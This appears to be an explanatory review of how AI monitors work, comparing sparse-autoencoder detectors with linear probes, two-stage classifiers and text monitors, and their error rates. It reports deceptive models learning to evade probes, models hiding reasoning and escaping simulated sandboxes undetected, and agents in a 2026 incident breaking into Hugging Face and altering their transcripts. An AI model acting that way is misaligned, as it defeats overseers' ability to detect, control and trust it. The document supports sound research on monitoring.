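The lies in this study were blatant, because each directly contradicted information the model had received. Subtler lies would probably be harder to catch, making it harder for a detector to reach the accuracy at which training favoured honesty. People can also deliberately defeat internal detectors.

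### Do other probes avoid these problems?

Supporters of SAEs can fairly reply that any detector based on activations can fail when the data or the model changes. Duan's results show that linear probes also fail after the model is retrained, and Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models learned to evade a linear probe. But a linear probe is easier to repair, because retraining it takes only some labelled examples and very little computation. An SAE detector may need a refitted dictionary and then a new classifier.

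Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical reason why linear probes can often be carried over. They prove that, under certain conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations related by

x′ = Mx + t

where M is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector. A probe with weights w and constant b then has an exact counterpart in the second model, with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and constant b′ = b − w′ · t. Retraining usually changes a model's outputs, so the exact result doesn't apply, but the researchers also prove an approximate version. In practice, they moved safety probes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral.

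The same argument makes detectors based on a few neurons look more fragile. Suppose a detector reads only the first neuron, and retraining changes the model so that the neuron's old value now equals 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second. A linear probe can recover the old value, but only by reading both neurons. SAE features are less tied to particular neurons because their scores are already weighted sums of the whole activation. Chen and colleagues used linear maps like this one to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes.

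In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) made a linear probe more complex by adding terms for combinations of neurons. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percent for some categories of harmful prompt in some models. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the gains may not carry over to new data.

SAE features have done better on new inputs in a few cases, including the questions about famous people and Anthropic's translated and encoded prompts about biological weapons. They did worse on DeepMind's unfamiliar jailbreaks and, on average, across the altered tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues tried. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of detector on the same model update. The SAE detector's lower accuracy would be a serious handicap under training pressure, because the models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments were most likely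 to learn to evade the detector when it missed many lies.

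## What would a monitor have to show before anyone relied on it?

Before anyone relied on a monitor for a severe risk, its developers would have to show that it rarely flags ordinary conversations, catches dangerous cases prepared by someone else, and adds something to methods that use fewer resources. None of the SAE or circuit-based detectors described so far has met that standard. Anthropic has tried a linear probe for weapons-related conversations on real traffic, and Rakuten uses SAE features to find personal data, which is much easier to detect than lies or hidden goals.

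### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose again that 100 of every million conversations are dangerous. A detector that catches 99 percent of them, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·t ÷ (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. When p is this small, f matters far more than t. Raising t to 100 percent would add one true alarm, but lowering f to 0.01 percent would remove about 9,900 false ones:

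| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the top row represents about 840 hours of work and the bottom row about 17.

Raising the cut-off lowers a detector's false positive rate but makes it miss more true cases. For example, Khan's toxin classifier had an AUROC above 0.9 but caught only 12 percent of toxins at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

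Demonstrating a low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of n harmless conversations, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its actual false positive rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Mei and Ma tested their classifiers on 150 harmless prompts, where even zero false alarms would have been compatible with a rate of nearly 2 percent.

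### A cheap check followed by a careful one

One remedy is to run a fast detector on every conversation and a slower, more accurate one only on those the first flags. In the example, the slower detector would receive 10,098 conversations, about 1 percent of the traffic. If it recognises 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises 94 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about half the alarms are real. Together, the two detectors miss five more dangerous conversations than the fast one would alone.

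This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If the slower one also flagged half of the faster one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain.

Anthropic describes a system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It looks for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate language model, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

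final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at each position t by

exp(sₜ) ÷ Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

where sₜ is the averaged score. If a harmless opening scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores 2, the opening gets less than 1 percent of the weight, so training does not push the probe to call it harmful. The averaging stops one odd token from raising an alarm.

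In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges for a closer check, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design in which a fine-tuned language model checked every exchange.

The probe also seems to provide information that a text classifier misses. On a set of jailbreak attempts, its scores matched a fine-tuned language model's less closely than two such models' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence for reading activations, but the probe did not need an SAE.

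Paid attackers then made about 198,000 attempts on the system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, but the numbers of weaknesses are too small to show which system was safer. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the earlier system either, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

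Anthropic's results don't show how many of the flagged exchanges were dangerous. If 100 in a million exchanges were dangerous and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. The task also suits a probe well, because Anthropic could generate plenty of labelled examples and the harmful content appears in the text, neither of which is true of a hidden goal.

Oldfield and colleagues build the stages into one detector. It starts as a linear probe and adds terms for combinations of neurons only while the estimated probability of harm lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ at 0.2, it stops checking a prompt that scores 0.95 but continues with one that scores 0.6. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. The detector will miss a jailbreak that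 the linear probe confidently scores as harmless, because it stops before computing the later terms.

### Tests the builders do not control

A developer should fix a monitor's cut-off before seeing the test cases. Wagle and colleagues chose their jailbreak cut-off after seeing the results, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would detect new attacks. The Apollo probe's poor classifications in tests with models trained to keep secrets showed that the cut-off also has to suit the setting.

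Someone other than the monitor's builders should prepare the test cases and withhold the answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, which was set up this way, investigators distrusted a probe that was giving useful evidence. A blind test therefore also measures whether people can act on a detector's output. Developers would need to repeat such tests whenever the model or its users change, because either change can make a detector fail.

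The comparison should include linear and attention probes trained on the same data, and a language model that reads the text. The most important measure is how many dangerous conversations the new detector catches that the others miss. Suppose a probe catches 90 of 100 dangerous conversations. An SAE detector that catches 88 of the same 90 adds nothing. One that catches only 70 could be worth adding if those include eight of the ten the probe missed and it raises few false alarms.

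The same comparison should include compute time. A linear probe adds almost none per token, while an attribution graph takes anywhere from about a second to most of an hour, depending on the model and the transcoders. Circuit tracing would therefore make more sense for examining a few alarms than for screening all traffic.

### Judging the explanation

A reviewer also needs evidence to check, which SAEs and attribution graphs are supposed to provide. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging such evidence, because researchers often choose favourable examples, leave out simple baselines and prefer persuasive explanations to accurate ones.

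| Dimension | Question to ask about a monitor's features or circuits |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when researchers change those parts of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| Stability | Do the same parts turn up with another random start or a reworded prompt? |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and do they affect little else? |
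| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation? |

Several of these have simple measures. For whether a set of features affects little else, the survey uses

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours

If switching off some features lowers a deception score by 0.3 and two unrelated scores by 0.1 each, specificity is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. For the last dimension, it uses

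explanation utility = chance of a correct prediction with the explanation − chance without it

The same measure would work for people who review alarms. If they judge 70 percent of alarms correctly from the text alone and 82 percent when they also see the features, the features add 12 percentage points to their accuracy. The figure could be negative if a feature's label misleads them.

The survey recommends choosing the behaviour and the baselines first, varying the random starts and settings, then reporting all five results, including failures. It acknowledges that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that human studies are slow and expensive.

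The framework's five dimensions apply more to explanations than to alarms, and none of them measures the false positive rate. Causal evidence matters most when a reviewer treats a feature as the reason for the model's behaviour, or when an auditor treats the feature's absence as a sign of safety.

### When silence means little

False confidence may be the most insidious risk of this kind of research, according to Barez and colleagues. In their hypothetical example, analysts examine 30 percent of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit. Suppose the analysts had put the chance of such a circuit at 10 percent, thought it equally likely to be anywhere, and were certain to recognise it. After the search, the chance would be

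(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

Finding nothing would therefore lower their estimate only from 10 to about 7 percent. In a real search, the analysts might also fail to recognise the circuit. There is also no agreed way to measure how much of a model's computation a search has covered.

According to the survey, researchers should therefore state what they examined. Others can check the claim "We found no deception circuit among the parts with the highest 10 percent of attribution scores", but "no deception circuit exists" goes well beyond the evidence. Even careful explanations of small networks have needed revision. In 2023, researchers published an account of how such networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third team found in 2025 that both were incomplete.

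A monitor can also fail without any error message. If an SAE feature stops firing on dangerous requests, the log looks the same as if there had been no such requests. Barez and colleagues recommend tracking performance on live data, testing against attackers who know how the safeguards work, and switching to more cautious responses when a monitor breaks down.

One way to track a monitor's performance is to mix known dangerous examples into the traffic. If the monitor really catches 95 percent of them, the chance that it misses 5 or more out of 20 is about 0.3 percent, so that many misses would suggest it is performing worse than claimed. This tests the monitor only against dangers that somebody has thought to include.

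### Rakuten's personal-data detector

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes what the two companies call the first known business use of SAEs to safeguard a language model. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents, in English and Japanese. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained its detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Developers of monitors for severe risks face a similar problem because they have few real examples to train on.

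The team ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside Rakuten's main model and trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one of Llama's layers. A classifier then used the features to decide whether each token belonged to one of the four kinds of personal data. On real messages, it found more personal data than classifiers using raw activations, including attention probes. This is one of the better results for SAE features because it includes a comparison with attention probes, which several earlier studies had left out.

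The result surprised the team, who suggest that the gap between synthetic and real messages may have been unusually large, or that their fairly small dictionary split concepts less. The detector also judged single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English text alone, SAE features lost their advantage, but that test used familiar data and different SAEs.

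The team also tested a simpler alternative by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item and outperformed it at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because a company that already runs the extra model can add another detector at very little cost.

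The SAE detector also reached an F1 of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when the team asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. Larger language models performed about as well as the detector but cost 10 to 500 times as much. The researchers say the features were easy to interpret but don't report the evidence, so we can't tell from the study whether the features helped reviewers.

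The Rakuten system shows that SAE features can remain useful when a detector moves from synthetic to real data. But personal data is common and easy to define, a reviewer can confirm a phone number in seconds, and customers usually have no reason to disguise theirs. A monitor for deception or weapons development would have far fewer real examples to train on, and some of the people or models it monitored would try to evade it.

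### Reading what the model writes

Developers typically monitor agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) by having another AI model read their actions and written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This method is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the institute reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

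The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

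In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 percent of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

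OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures.

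These trends make internal detectors more desirable but not more accurate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. For now, there is a stronger case for using an internal detector in addition to reading the text than for using it as a substitute.

A security incident in July 2026 illustrates both points. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running. The blogger Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had altered small parts of roughly 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated.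 The altered transcripts are a reason to want internal evidence. But as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations, so the incident can't show whether an internal detector would have worked.

### Can anyone verify a safety claim?

Governments increasingly want evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives and cannot cause a catastrophe. In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) of Lexsi Labs argue that behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability.

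Researchers reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and compared the access needed for each document's evidence with the access outside evaluators normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. They gave the worst grade to California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, concluding that its claims about catastrophic risk require access to a model's internals that outside evaluators usually lack. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework did best, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test from outputs. The grades depend on the researchers' judgement of what evaluators should be able to obtain.

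Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural tests. They also propose that developers extend voluntary pre-release access so that evaluators can use linear probes, swap activations between runs to test causes, and compare a model before and after training. They do not include SAEs or circuit tracing among these methods.

Internal methods don't establish absence either, and the position paper accepts that they are not mature enough to close the gap alone. Part of its case rests on the Apollo lie-detection probe, which it cites as catching 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues corrected that figure to 73.2 percent. A regulator who accepted a clean probe result as proof of honesty would make the same mistake that the paper attributes to behavioural testing.

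Others emphasise that the tools are immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. They note that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours, and they recommend using both interpretability and behavioural evidence. The AuditBench results suggest that behavioural methods can uncover some hidden behaviour, even if they cannot prove that none remains.

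Better access would at least let outsiders test the competing claims on the strongest models. Being on site does not always provide that access. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, METR reported that it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Even if evaluators had full access and found no problems, readers would need to know how much of the model they had examined and how often their tools had found deliberately planted problems. If a developer kept those details confidential, outsiders could not tell whether the search had been thorough.
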